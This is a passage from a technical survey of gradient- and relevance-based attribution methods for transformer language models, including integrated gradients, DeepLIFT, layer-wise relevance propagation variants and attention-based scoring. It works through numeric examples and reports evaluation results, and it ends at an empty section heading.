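SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over copies of the input with random noise added. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, describes the purpose as reducing the noise in plain gradients. SmoothGrad needs no baseline, but it only samples gradients near the input. For the flat function at *x* = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never move the input into the sloping part below 1, so the score stays at 0. For AND and OR, the noise averages out and SmoothGrad gives the same 1 and 0 as the plain gradient. IG detects the redundancy in OR because it moves both inputs towards the baseline, which SmoothGrad doesn't do.

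DeepLIFT is a borderline case for this section because it alters backpropagation. At each nonlinear function, it replaces the derivative with the slope between the baseline value and the actual value. In the flat function, the argument of the max goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, while the output of the max goes from 1 to 0. The slope is therefore 1/2, and DeepLIFT gives *x* an attribution of 1, the same as IG, using a single backward pass.

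The drawback is that the result can depend on how someone writes the function. Take these two, with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), where ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*):

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They are equal for all inputs, but DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first and 2 and −1 for the second. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, since gradients depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and consider it essential. SmoothGrad has it too, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Requiring it is reasonable for token scores but harder to justify for component scores, where we want to explain the implementation itself. Methods that change the backward pass with rules for particular operations, including GIM,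 generally lack it.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but a head can attend strongly to a position without passing on any information from it that affects the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed this in 2021 by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight. Their method, usually called GAE, drops the negative products, averages the rest over heads, and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. The matrix multiplication accounts for information that travels from a token to the output through several intermediate positions.

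The product is the estimate Nanda described for the effect of setting an attention weight to zero, so it has the usual weakness of relying on the gradient at a single point. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) contrasts it in this respect with IG, which uses gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapted the idea to models that generate text one token at a time. Their method, Grad-ELLM, explains the logit of the next token. For each layer, it takes the attention output *o* at the last position and computes

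H_i = ReLU( Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic )

The channel weight *w_c* is the gradient of the logit with respect to entry *c* of *o*, *v_ic* is entry *c* of the value vector at position *i*, and the token weight λ_i measures how strongly the last position attends to position *i*. The ReLU discards evidence against the token.

If λ_i were the ordinary attention weight *s_i*, *H_i* would be the positive part of the same product as before, the attention weight times its gradient. This is because the output *o* is the sum of the value vectors weighted by *s*, so the gradient with respect to *s_i* is Σ_c *w_c v_ic*. Huang and Chan instead set the token weights by rescaling the attention scores before the softmax so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Scores of 8, 6 and 0 give softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, but token weights of 1, 0.75 and 0. The second token may contain much the same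 information as the first, and rescaling makes it more visible in the attribution. However, *H_i* then no longer estimates the effect of any particular ablation.

Unlike GAE, Grad-ELLM adds up these scores over several layers without following information between positions. If an early layer copies "blue" to the question mark and the last position reads it from there, the score goes to the question mark rather than to "blue".

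On movie reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Huang and Chan measured 0.32 seconds per example for Grad-ELLM, compared with 0.63 for gradient times input and 6.45 for IG with 16 steps. Grad-ELLM had the best average on their test of removing important tokens, but not on their test of keeping them. For each model and dataset, they added up the number of layers that scored best on the same kind of test, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such a setting. IG may also have been at a disadvantage, because 16 steps is below the recommended range.

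### Choice of path and baseline

IG uses a straight line, but other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. In the AND example, if we move *x*₁ from 0 to 1 first and then *x*₂, the derivative with respect to *x*₁ is 0 while *x*₁ moves, because *x*₂ is still 0. So *x*₁ gets a score of 0 and *x*₂ gets 1. Reversing the order swaps the scores. For OR, the input that moves first gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0.

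Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry. If two inputs have interchangeable roles and equal values, they should get equal scores, and the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this. Moving the inputs one at a time and averaging over all possible orders also ensures it. This average is the Shapley value, the idea from game theory behind the attribution method SHAP. IG and the Shapley value can disagree. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, IG gives 1 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂, because *x*₁ is smaller all along the line, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point. Several proofs show that IG is the only method with certain desirable properties, but each fixes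 the class of methods and the path in advance.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the properties themselves. They consider methods that are complete, give zero to inputs with no effect, and are linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. They prove that any such method equals the gradient times the distance to the baseline, plus a remainder. For suitably well-behaved methods, the remainder is small if the model has little curvature, so these methods give nearly the same attributions for a nearly linear model. The result is of little use for transformers, because the bound on the remainder also grows with the number of input dimensions, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has millions.

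The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding for text, because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors. That argument is weaker for models such as Llama, where RMSNorm removes differences in embedding length before the first attention block.

### Unnatural inputs along the path

An embedding halfway between "blue" and a blank space corresponds to no word, so IG averages gradients at points where the model's behaviour may have little to do with how it handles text. *Jacobian Scopes* gives an example in which "Columbia" is the decisive word, but IG with a zero baseline assigned most of the influence to tokens near the start of the context. Gradients close to the baseline, where the input looked least like text, were large and dominated the average.

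RMSNorm can explain the large gradients. It rescales the embedding, so the first attention block receives the same input whether the embedding is at 1% of its normal size or at full size. But at 1%, a small sideways shift turns the vector 100 times as far, which makes the gradient 100 times as large. Nearly all the change in this block's input happens close to zero, and a sum with 20 evenly spaced points misses it because the first point is at 5%. Checking whether the attributions add up to the right total should reveal the problem.

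The example is weaker evidence against IG in general. *Jacobian Scopes* scored each token by the length of a vector, which discards the signs and gives up completeness, and this may have caused some of the distortion. *GrAInS*, by contrast, found IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad on language models.

A better baseline also helps. Madsen and colleagues start the path from the mask embedding, which their model learned to treat as missing information. The model was trained on the two ends of this path but not on the embeddings between them, although the paper describes the whole path as states seen in training. For component scores, averaging the gradients on the original and counterfactual prompts avoids unnatural inputs completely, and it did nearly as well as EAP-IG in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

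### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proved that IG and SHAP can be no better than guessing at whether moving one input slightly from its current value will raise or lower the output, or change it at all.

A one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 1 shows this. The first model is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The second rises from 0 with slope 3 until it reaches 2 at *x* = 2/3, then falls with slope −3, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness IG gives *x* a score of 1 in both models. But increasing *x* slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The plain gradient correctly reflects this difference, since it is 1 for the first model and −3 for the second.

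The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Let *p* be the probability of a correct answer in the worst case among models with the first behaviour, and *q* the same for the second. Then *p* + *q* ≤ 1, and a coin toss already achieves *p* + *q* = 1. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. It therefore needs a baseline outside the region where the model is fixed, and a class of models flexible enough to be changed this way, such as neural networks.

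This result describes the worst case, which trained networks might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and IG and SHAP still performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include language models.

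The theorem doesn't cover the question that token attributions usually address, which is what happens when a baseline replaces a token. The proof relies on altering the model between the end of the change being studied and the baseline, but this change ends at the baseline. Even so, IG can't reliably answer the replacement question, because it gives the same scores for AND and OR. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradient scores or EAP, because they aren't complete, but that isn't evidence that they are right.

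Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations when the question is about small changes. In their example, a test of whether a model responds to a 5% change in any of ten features needs about 20,000 evaluations to detect a real response more than 90% of the time. Measuring the effect of replacing one token with a baseline takes only one extra run.

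## Changing the backward pass at normalization layers, products and activations

Integrated gradients needs several passes of ordinary backpropagation, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, with modified derivatives at the operations where plain gradients go wrong. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to find the pixels that an image classifier relied on, and later researchers wrote rules for transformers. Two of GIM's three modifications, the ones at normalization layers and at products, are also LRP rules.

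### Conservation

LRP starts with the target score *z* at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. The share that reaches a unit is the unit's relevance. The rules are designed for conservation, which means the relevances in each layer add up to *z*.

Take a linear layer with inputs *x_i*, weights *w_ij* and outputs *y_j* = Σ_i *x_i w_ij*. Each output divides its relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

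R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / y_j) R_j

Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output of 10, and the output's relevance is 5. The inputs then receive 3 and 2. If they contributed 16 and −6 instead, they would receive 8 and −3, which also add up to 5. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early application of LRP to transformers. It used LRP to rank attention heads, so it stopped the backward pass there instead of continuing to the tokens.

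Conservation resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, but it applies at every layer and accounts for the whole target score instead of the difference from a chosen baseline. It is a weak requirement, because an attribution can satisfy it without explaining anything. For the kettle prompt, giving each of the twelve tokens an equal share of the target score of 4.0 would satisfy it. We therefore need other evidence that a conserving method is faithful.

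Many implementations don't conserve relevance exactly, because the model's bias terms absorb some of it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests checking the code by setting all biases to zero and seeing whether the token scores add up to the logit.

### Running the rules as modified gradients

For linear layers, the LRP rule is the same as gradient times input. Let *g_j* be the derivative of the target score with respect to *y_j*, and suppose *R_j* = *y_j g_j*. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to *x_i* is Σ_j *w_ij g_j*. Multiplying by *x_i* and replacing *g_j* with *R_j*/*y_j* gives the formula above. Ordinary backpropagation therefore computes the relevances without dividing by *y_j*, which can be close to zero. Explicit implementations of LRP do divide by *y_j*, so they add a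 small constant ε to the denominator.

Other operations break conservation, and a theorem of Euler's shows by how much. If multiplying all inputs of a function *f* by a positive number *c* multiplies its output by *c*^k, then

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)

For a linear function without a bias, *k* is 1, so the gradient-times-input scores add up to the output. Normalization removes the length of its input, so *k* is 0 and the scores add up to zero. For a product of two quantities that both depend linearly on the input, *k* is 2 and the scores add up to twice the output. The LRP rules for normalization and products change the derivatives so that the scores add up to the output.

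A programmer can do this without writing a new backward pass. Let const(*u*) stand for a quantity that has the value *u* in the forward pass but that the backward pass treats as a constant. In PyTorch, the function `detach()` does this. The main rules are then:

- Normalization: RMSNorm(h) = h · const(√d / ‖h‖)
- Product: ab = ½ab + const(½ab)
- Activation function: g(x) = x · const(g(x) / x)
- Attention with constant weights: o = const(s) V

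Both sides of each line have the same value, so the model's output doesn't change. Arras and colleagues prove that multiplying the resulting gradients by the activations gives the same relevances as the explicit rules. Their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevances layer by layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same formulation on forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples to measure how much the forecast depends on that input.

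LRP has no explicit baseline, but it implicitly uses a baseline of zero, as gradient times input does. This matters when GIM and other methods combine the same rules with a counterfactual prompt.

### Normalization

Take *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* / ‖*x*‖ with *x* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 1). The length of *x* is 5, so *f* = 7/5 = 1.4. The gradient has two terms, one for the numerator and one for the length:

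∂f/∂x = w / ‖x‖ − (w·x) x / ‖x‖³ = (0.2, 0.2) − (0.168, 0.224) = (0.032, −0.024)

Gradient times input is therefore 0.096 for the first entry and −0.096 for the second. The second entry gets a negative score even though it supplies more than half of the output. Normalization freeze treats the length as a constant, which removes the second term from the gradient. The gradient becomes (0.2, 0.2), and the scores are 0.6 and 0.8.

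| | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.096 | −0.096 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, scale frozen | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| True effect of setting the entry alone to zero | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last row shows that the frozen scores don't predict single ablations either. Setting the first entry to zero removes its contribution of 0.6, but it also shortens the vector from 5 to 4, which raises the second entry's contribution from 0.8 to 1.0, so the output falls by only 0.4. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as a source of self-repair in language models. The plain gradient includes this compensation and underestimates the effect. The frozen gradient gives the drop of 0.6 that would occur if the scale stayed at 5.

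That prediction is exact whenever the replacement has the same length as the original. Suppose a counterfactual prompt changes (3, 4) to (5, 0). The output falls by 0.4, from 1.4 to 1, and the frozen estimate of this drop is (3 − 5) · 0.2 + (4 − 0) · 0.2 = 0.4. The plain gradient gives −0.16, which has the wrong sign. Activations from two similar prompts should often have similar lengths, so freezing the scale seems better suited to counterfactual baselines than to zero baselines, where removing a large component can change the scale a lot.

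A Llama model computes its logits by applying a normalization and then a linear map. If we score the direct contributions of all components at the last position with plain gradients and a baseline of zero, the scores must therefore add up to almost zero, whether the target logit is 4 or 40. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse. In models that use LayerNorm, the rule freezes only the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it stays in the backward pass.

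### Products

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem at products with a one-dimensional attention score. Let the input be *X* = 3, the query *Q* = 4*X* = 12 and the key *K* = 5*X* = 15, so their product is *A* = 180. Setting *X* to zero lowers *A* by 180, but the gradient is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, so the estimate is 3·120 = 360. The first term of the gradient gives the effect through the query with the key held at 15, and the second gives the effect through the key with the query held at 12. Each term multiplied by *X* is 180, which is the entire drop.

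The halving rule divides the gradient by two and gives the correct 180. Edin and colleagues call it Gradient Norm, but it is unrelated to the gradient norm that measures a model's sensitivity to a token. LRP researchers call it the uniform rule or the half-rule. GIM applies it at three products in each layer: attention weights times values, queries times keys, and the two factors of the gated MLP.

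Halving the gradient estimate gives the true change in this example because the baseline is zero. With a baseline of 1, *A* falls from 180 to 20, a true change of 160. The gradient estimate is 2·120 = 240, and halving it gives 120, which is 40 too low.

| Baseline | True change | Gradient estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 |

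In general, the true change is 20(*X* − *X̃*)(*X* + *X̃*), while the halved estimate is 20(*X* − *X̃*)*X*. Halving therefore underestimates the size of the change for any baseline *X̃* above zero, though it is still closer than the plain gradient when *X̃* is less than half of *X*. For small changes, the plain gradient is nearly right, and halving makes it wrong by a factor of two. This is a concern for circuit localization, where researchers choose counterfactual prompts that change as little as possible.

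Halving the gradient at each product can change the ranking of components because it does not scale all scores by the same factor. A component can influence an attention head's output through the head's values, queries and keys. The route through the values crosses one product, so its gradient is halved, while the routes through the queries and keys cross two, so their gradients are divided by four. The rule therefore halves the weight of a component's effect on where the head attends, relative to its effect on what the head copies.

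Halving also gives the wrong score when a component feeds only one factor. Suppose one component supplies the entire query of 12 and another supplies the entire key of 15. Removing either one lowers *A* by 180. The plain gradient correctly gives 180 for each, while halving gives 90. The product behaves like the AND function here, and the halved scores, like those from integrated gradients, add up to the joint effect of 180. Both errors can occur within one attention head. When the colon in the kettle prompt attends to "blue" in the first layer, the query depends only on the colon and the key only on "blue", so the plain gradient doesn't double-count "blue" in the attention score. But "blue" affects both its attention weight and its value, so the plain gradient can double-count it when the head multiplies the two.

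Edin and colleagues concede that dividing by two is too coarse for components that contribute more to one factor than to the other, but they defend it with an experiment. They removed each modification from GIM in turn and measured how far the model's output fell when they deleted the highest-ranked tokens. With Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the score was 0.69 for full GIM, 0.45 without halving and 0.36 without normalization freeze. Halving and normalization freeze helped much more together than either did alone.

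The benefit of freezing was less clear on Qwen-2.5 3B. Removing the freeze improved the same score on five of six datasets, including a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 on hate-speech detection. Results on a companion test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens, got worse on five of the six. Freezing thus seems to help find a set of tokens that is enough for the answer, but in this model it doesn't reliably help find the tokens whose removal does the most damage.

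### Activation functions

Activation functions such as SiLU also break conservation, though less severely. At *x* = 2, SiLU has the value 1.76 and the slope 1.09, so gradient times input gives 2.18. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near *x* = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though setting the input to zero would raise the output by about 0.28.

The identity rule passes the relevance of the output to the input unchanged. As a modified gradient, it replaces the derivative of the activation function with *g*(*x*)/*x*, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. For SiLU this ratio is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), which is 0.88 at *x* = 2, and multiplying it by the input gives the SiLU output, 1.76. DeepLIFT would use the same slope with a baseline of zero. The identity rule has the same limitation as halving, since this slope can poorly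 predict the effect of a small change. GIM has no such rule and keeps the activation function's ordinary derivative.

In a gated MLP, the product passes half of its relevance to the up-projection and half to the SiLU output, and the identity rule passes that second half on to the gate's input. If the normalization scale is also frozen, the total relevance at the block's input equals the total at its output.

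### Attention weights

An attention head multiplies values by weights that come from a softmax, so a rule for products alone doesn't determine how to treat the head. Ali and colleagues found in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) that existing methods can badly violate conservation in transformers. Their remedy, usually called CP-LRP, holds the attention weights and the scale of the normalization layers constant. The head then becomes a fixed weighted average of the value vectors, so all its relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. Edin and colleagues call the same method TransformerLRP.

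Achtibat and colleagues (2024) objected that this ignores how the model decides where to attend. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half of the head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It carries the second half back through the softmax with gradient times input, then splits the attention scores' relevance equally between the queries and keys. The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. For example, if all attention scores are zero, the weights are equal and nonzero, but each score times its gradient is zero, so the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues compare this loss to the relevance that a bias absorbs.

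RelP, a method from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, uses LRP in attribution patching. LRP gives a component with activation *a* a relevance of the form *a* · ρ, where ρ is the modified gradient. RelP replaces attribution patching's ordinary gradient with ρ and multiplies it by the difference between the component's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. It takes no more compute than attribution patching and agrees much better with activation patching for some components. However, the LRP rules conserve *a* · ρ, not the difference times ρ, so RelP's scores needn't add up to the change in the target score. Its use of halving also has the error described above for baselines other than zero.

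| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Proportional shares | Proportional shares | Proportional shares, with optional variants |
| Normalization | Scale held constant | Scale held constant | Scale held constant |
| Activation function | Identity rule, missing from early code | Identity rule | Identity rule |
| Attention weights times values | All to values | Half to each | All to values |
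| Attention softmax | Not used | Gradient times input | Not used |
| Queries times keys | Not used | Half to each | Not used |
| Gated MLP product | No rule of its own | Half to each | Half to each |

Linear layers can optionally use the ε-rule, which reduces noise through the stabilizing constant, or the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Arras and colleagues report that the first implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

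Arras and colleagues compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on about 28,600 sentences from Wikipedia in which the model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The researchers counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, using only sentences the model got right.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random |
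|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Both methods did far better than gradient times input, which was no better than random on GPT-2 small. AttnLRP did better on Llama and CP-LRP did better on GPT-2, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Grammar determines which token should matter in this test, so the test partly measures plausibility. It is still stronger than most tests of this kind, because a model that ignored the subject and followed the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb. But it doesn't settle whether to hold attention constant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that on BERT, CP-LRP matched the effects of removing single tokens more closely than AttnLRP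 did.

### What constant attention leaves out

In Anthropic's attribution graphs, the nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and the edges show how strongly one feature influences another. The original method froze the attention weights to make these influences linear, so the graphs left out any influence a feature had by changing those weights.

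*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes several prompts for which the resulting graphs were useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph led from the letter "B" in the list of options to the answer "B", but didn't show how the model identified B as the right option.

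Their solution is query-key attribution. An attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, the one that attends (the query side) and the one it attends to (the key side). If *u_i* is what feature *i* adds to the stream on the query side, and *v_j* is what feature *j* adds on the key side, then

attention score = Σ_i Σ_j u_iᵀ W_QK v_j

where *W_QK* combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also includes terms for biases and for the part of the stream that the features fail to capture. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so there is no need to divide the credit between the query and the key, as halving does. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, which tells them which heads' attention scores need explaining.

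In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of these heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), some heads use a feature for "opposite" on the query side. Suppressing this feature made the model predict words that also mean small.

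These interventions are better evidence than the graphs alone, but they required changing 3 to 10% of the model's heads at once. The researchers suspect that so many were needed because of self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to a token when an earlier head stops. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

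Query-key attributions explain attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing positions. The researchers still have to look for this competition by hand. The competition can also make the gradients of important attention scores cancel.

### How equal splitting depends on grouping

You et al. object that the halving rule can give different scores for the same function, depending on how the multiplication is grouped. In their example, a model multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2·3)·4, the rule gives 12 to the input 4 and 12 to the product 2·3, then splits the product's 12 equally between 2 and 3. If it computes 2·(3·4), the input 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

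| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Halving, 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Effect of setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Like DeepLIFT, halving therefore lacks implementation invariance. To test whether this matters outside toy arithmetic, You et al. trained a small attention model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They left out the softmax so that the model could compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) with the same weights and get the same output. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients and pixel removal each gave identical scores for both versions.

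Invariance alone didn't make the scores accurate. The correlation with the effects of removing pixels was close to zero for both versions of AttnLRP and −0.37 for integrated gradients. The model was small and had 85% accuracy, so these correlations may not carry over to language models. The result does show that the shares of credit depend partly on the order of operations. In (QKᵀ)V, the values get half of the credit and the queries and keys get a quarter each, while in Q(KᵀV) the queries get half. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, as the researchers acknowledge, so their result doesn't show that AttnLRP gives inconsistent scores for a given Llama model.

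As with DeepLIFT, this is a bigger problem for token scores than for component scores. You et al. suggest applying a single rule to a whole attention block, which would remove the intermediate splits, but they leave this to future work.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the shares adjustable. Its method, LTP, starts with the vector that the final matrix uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backward through a linearized model. A component's score is the dot product of its activation with the vector that arrives there, so LTP needs no counterfactual prompt. At each attention head, three weights that add up to one determine how much of the vector passes through the queries, keys and values. Two more weights do the same for the MLP's gate and up-projection.

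In tests of different weights on sentences about factual knowledge, token scores were best when the values and the up-projection, which carry content, received 50 to 70%. Component scores were best when that share was only about 20%, with the rest going to the queries, keys and gates, which control what passes through. The final setting for both is 50%, which gives the values a half and the queries and keys a quarter each, the same shares that repeated halving produces. Halving is therefore a reasonable compromise on this dataset, though not the best choice for either kind of score.

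LTP handles the softmax much as AttnLRP does, so it loses some relevance there, about 2.3% per layer on 200 of these sentences. At the tokens, the gap between the sum of the scores and the target logit was 0.73 on a normalized scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Scores that add up to zero would give a gap of 1, so LTP recovers only part of the logit. It still found important heads. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.1 8B, its scores for all 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80 with activation patching. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which the researchers attribute to roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect and whose order is mostly noise.

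### Relevance that belongs to positions

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers ignore word-order information. In GPT-2, the first layer receives the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. If one entry of this sum is 4, with 3 from the token embedding and 1 from the position embedding, then a quarter of its relevance belongs to the position. Scoring only the token embedding drops that quarter and breaks conservation.

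Their method treats each input as a token together with its position and adds the position's relevance to the token's score. Llama has no position embeddings and instead rotates the queries and keys in every layer. The method treats each rotation as another product and gives the rotation matrix half of the relevance. This requires a method such as AttnLRP that sends relevance to the queries and keys, because CP-LRP sends them none to divide.

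On movie reviews with Llama-2 7B, adding position relevance to AttnLRP raised a score based on masking tokens from 0.779 to 0.796. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3 8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377, and position relevance alone scored 0.374, so it carries information. But the gains may not come from restoring conservation. The method keeps only positive contributions when it adds up relevance across layers, so the final scores no longer add up to the output. Without this way of combining the layers, the score on movie reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP.

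### Rules for operations instead of modules

Most LRP toolboxes also need new code for every new architecture, because they define rules for whole modules, such as an attention block. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its system, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for backpropagation. Across 15 architectures, including Llama-3.2 1B and the speech model Whisper, DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs, without model-specific code.

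The main difficulty is that PyTorch stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The derivative of *a* + *b* is 1 with respect to both terms, so PyTorch stores neither, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division by creating a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds an operation that did store a usable value. It then recomputes the missing terms from that value and divides the relevance.

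Even for a single operation, there is more than one rule for dividing relevance among the inputs. In their example for addition, Lee and Millan Arias divide it in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. If 5 and −4 sum to 1 and the relevance is 1, the terms get about 0.56 and 0.44. The usual rule keeps the signs and gives them 5 and −4. Both rules conserve relevance, but only the usual one shows that the second term reduced the sum.

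DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a vision transformer in a test that masks the most and least relevant parts of an image. DynamicLRP processed about 60% more images per second but used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with AttnLRP's 0.96 GB. The researchers had tuned its rules to behave like AttnLRP's and skipped the softmax in this experiment, so the result supports the implementation rather than a new way of assigning relevance.

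## Why the gradient through the attention softmax can vanish

Credit for a head's attention pattern must pass back through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys. With ordinary gradients, very little of that credit may get through, even when the pattern is essential to the answer. Halving the gradient at products can't restore credit lost at the softmax. AttnLRP has the same problem because it uses the ordinary gradient through the softmax.

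### The derivative

Let *g_k* be the derivative of the target score *z* with respect to the attention weight *s_k*. As we saw with Grad-ELLM, this is the dot product of the gradient at the head's output *o* and the value vector *v_k*:

g_k = (∂z/∂o) · v_k

This is how much position *k* contributes to the target per unit of attention, and we'll call it the position's contribution.

Raising the score *a_j* slightly increases *s_j* at the rate *s_j*(1 − *s_j*) and decreases every other weight *s_k* at the rate *s_j s_k*. By the chain rule,

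∂z/∂a_j = s_j (1 − s_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k g_k

The weights sum to one, so 1 − *s_j* is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Each term is the gain from moving a little attention from position *k* to position *j*. We can also write the result as *s_j*(*g_j* − *ḡ*), where *ḡ* = Σ_k *s_k g_k* is the attention-weighted average contribution. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same expression with the training loss in place of *z*. A vanishing gradient makes sense during training. Moving attention between two equally helpful positions gains nothing, so there is no reason to change the scores. The vanishing gradient is a problem only when we use it to measure importance.

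### An example with three positions

Suppose the kettle prompt states twice that the kettle is blue. A head at the colon attends equally to both copies of "blue" and a little to "The". We ignore all other tokens. The scores for these three tokens are (2, 2, 0), and their contributions are (1, 1, 0). The weights are about (0.468, 0.468, 0.063), so the head adds 0.937 to the target.

Removing a position here means excluding it from the softmax, as if its score were minus infinity. The remaining weights then grow so that they sum to one again.

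| Position removed | Weight × contribution | Gradient for its score | Drop in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "blue" | 0.468 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Second "blue" | 0.468 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| "The" | 0 | −0.059 | −0.063 |
| Both copies of "blue" | 0.937 | | 0.937 |

When we remove the first "blue", most of its attention goes to the second, which contributes just as much, so the target falls by only 0.056. Removing both moves the attention to "The", and the whole 0.937 disappears. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and removing one position has no effect.

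Credit that flows through the value vectors doesn't cross the softmax, so each copy of "blue" still gets 0.468 by that route, as the second column shows (or half of that with the halving rule). The small gradients affect the components that made the head attend to "blue", such as an earlier head that marked these tokens as the kettle's colour. Edge attribution patching therefore gives the edges into a head's query and key inputs scores that are too low to reflect the joint effect. The edges into its value input don't have this problem.

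### Saturation and cancellation

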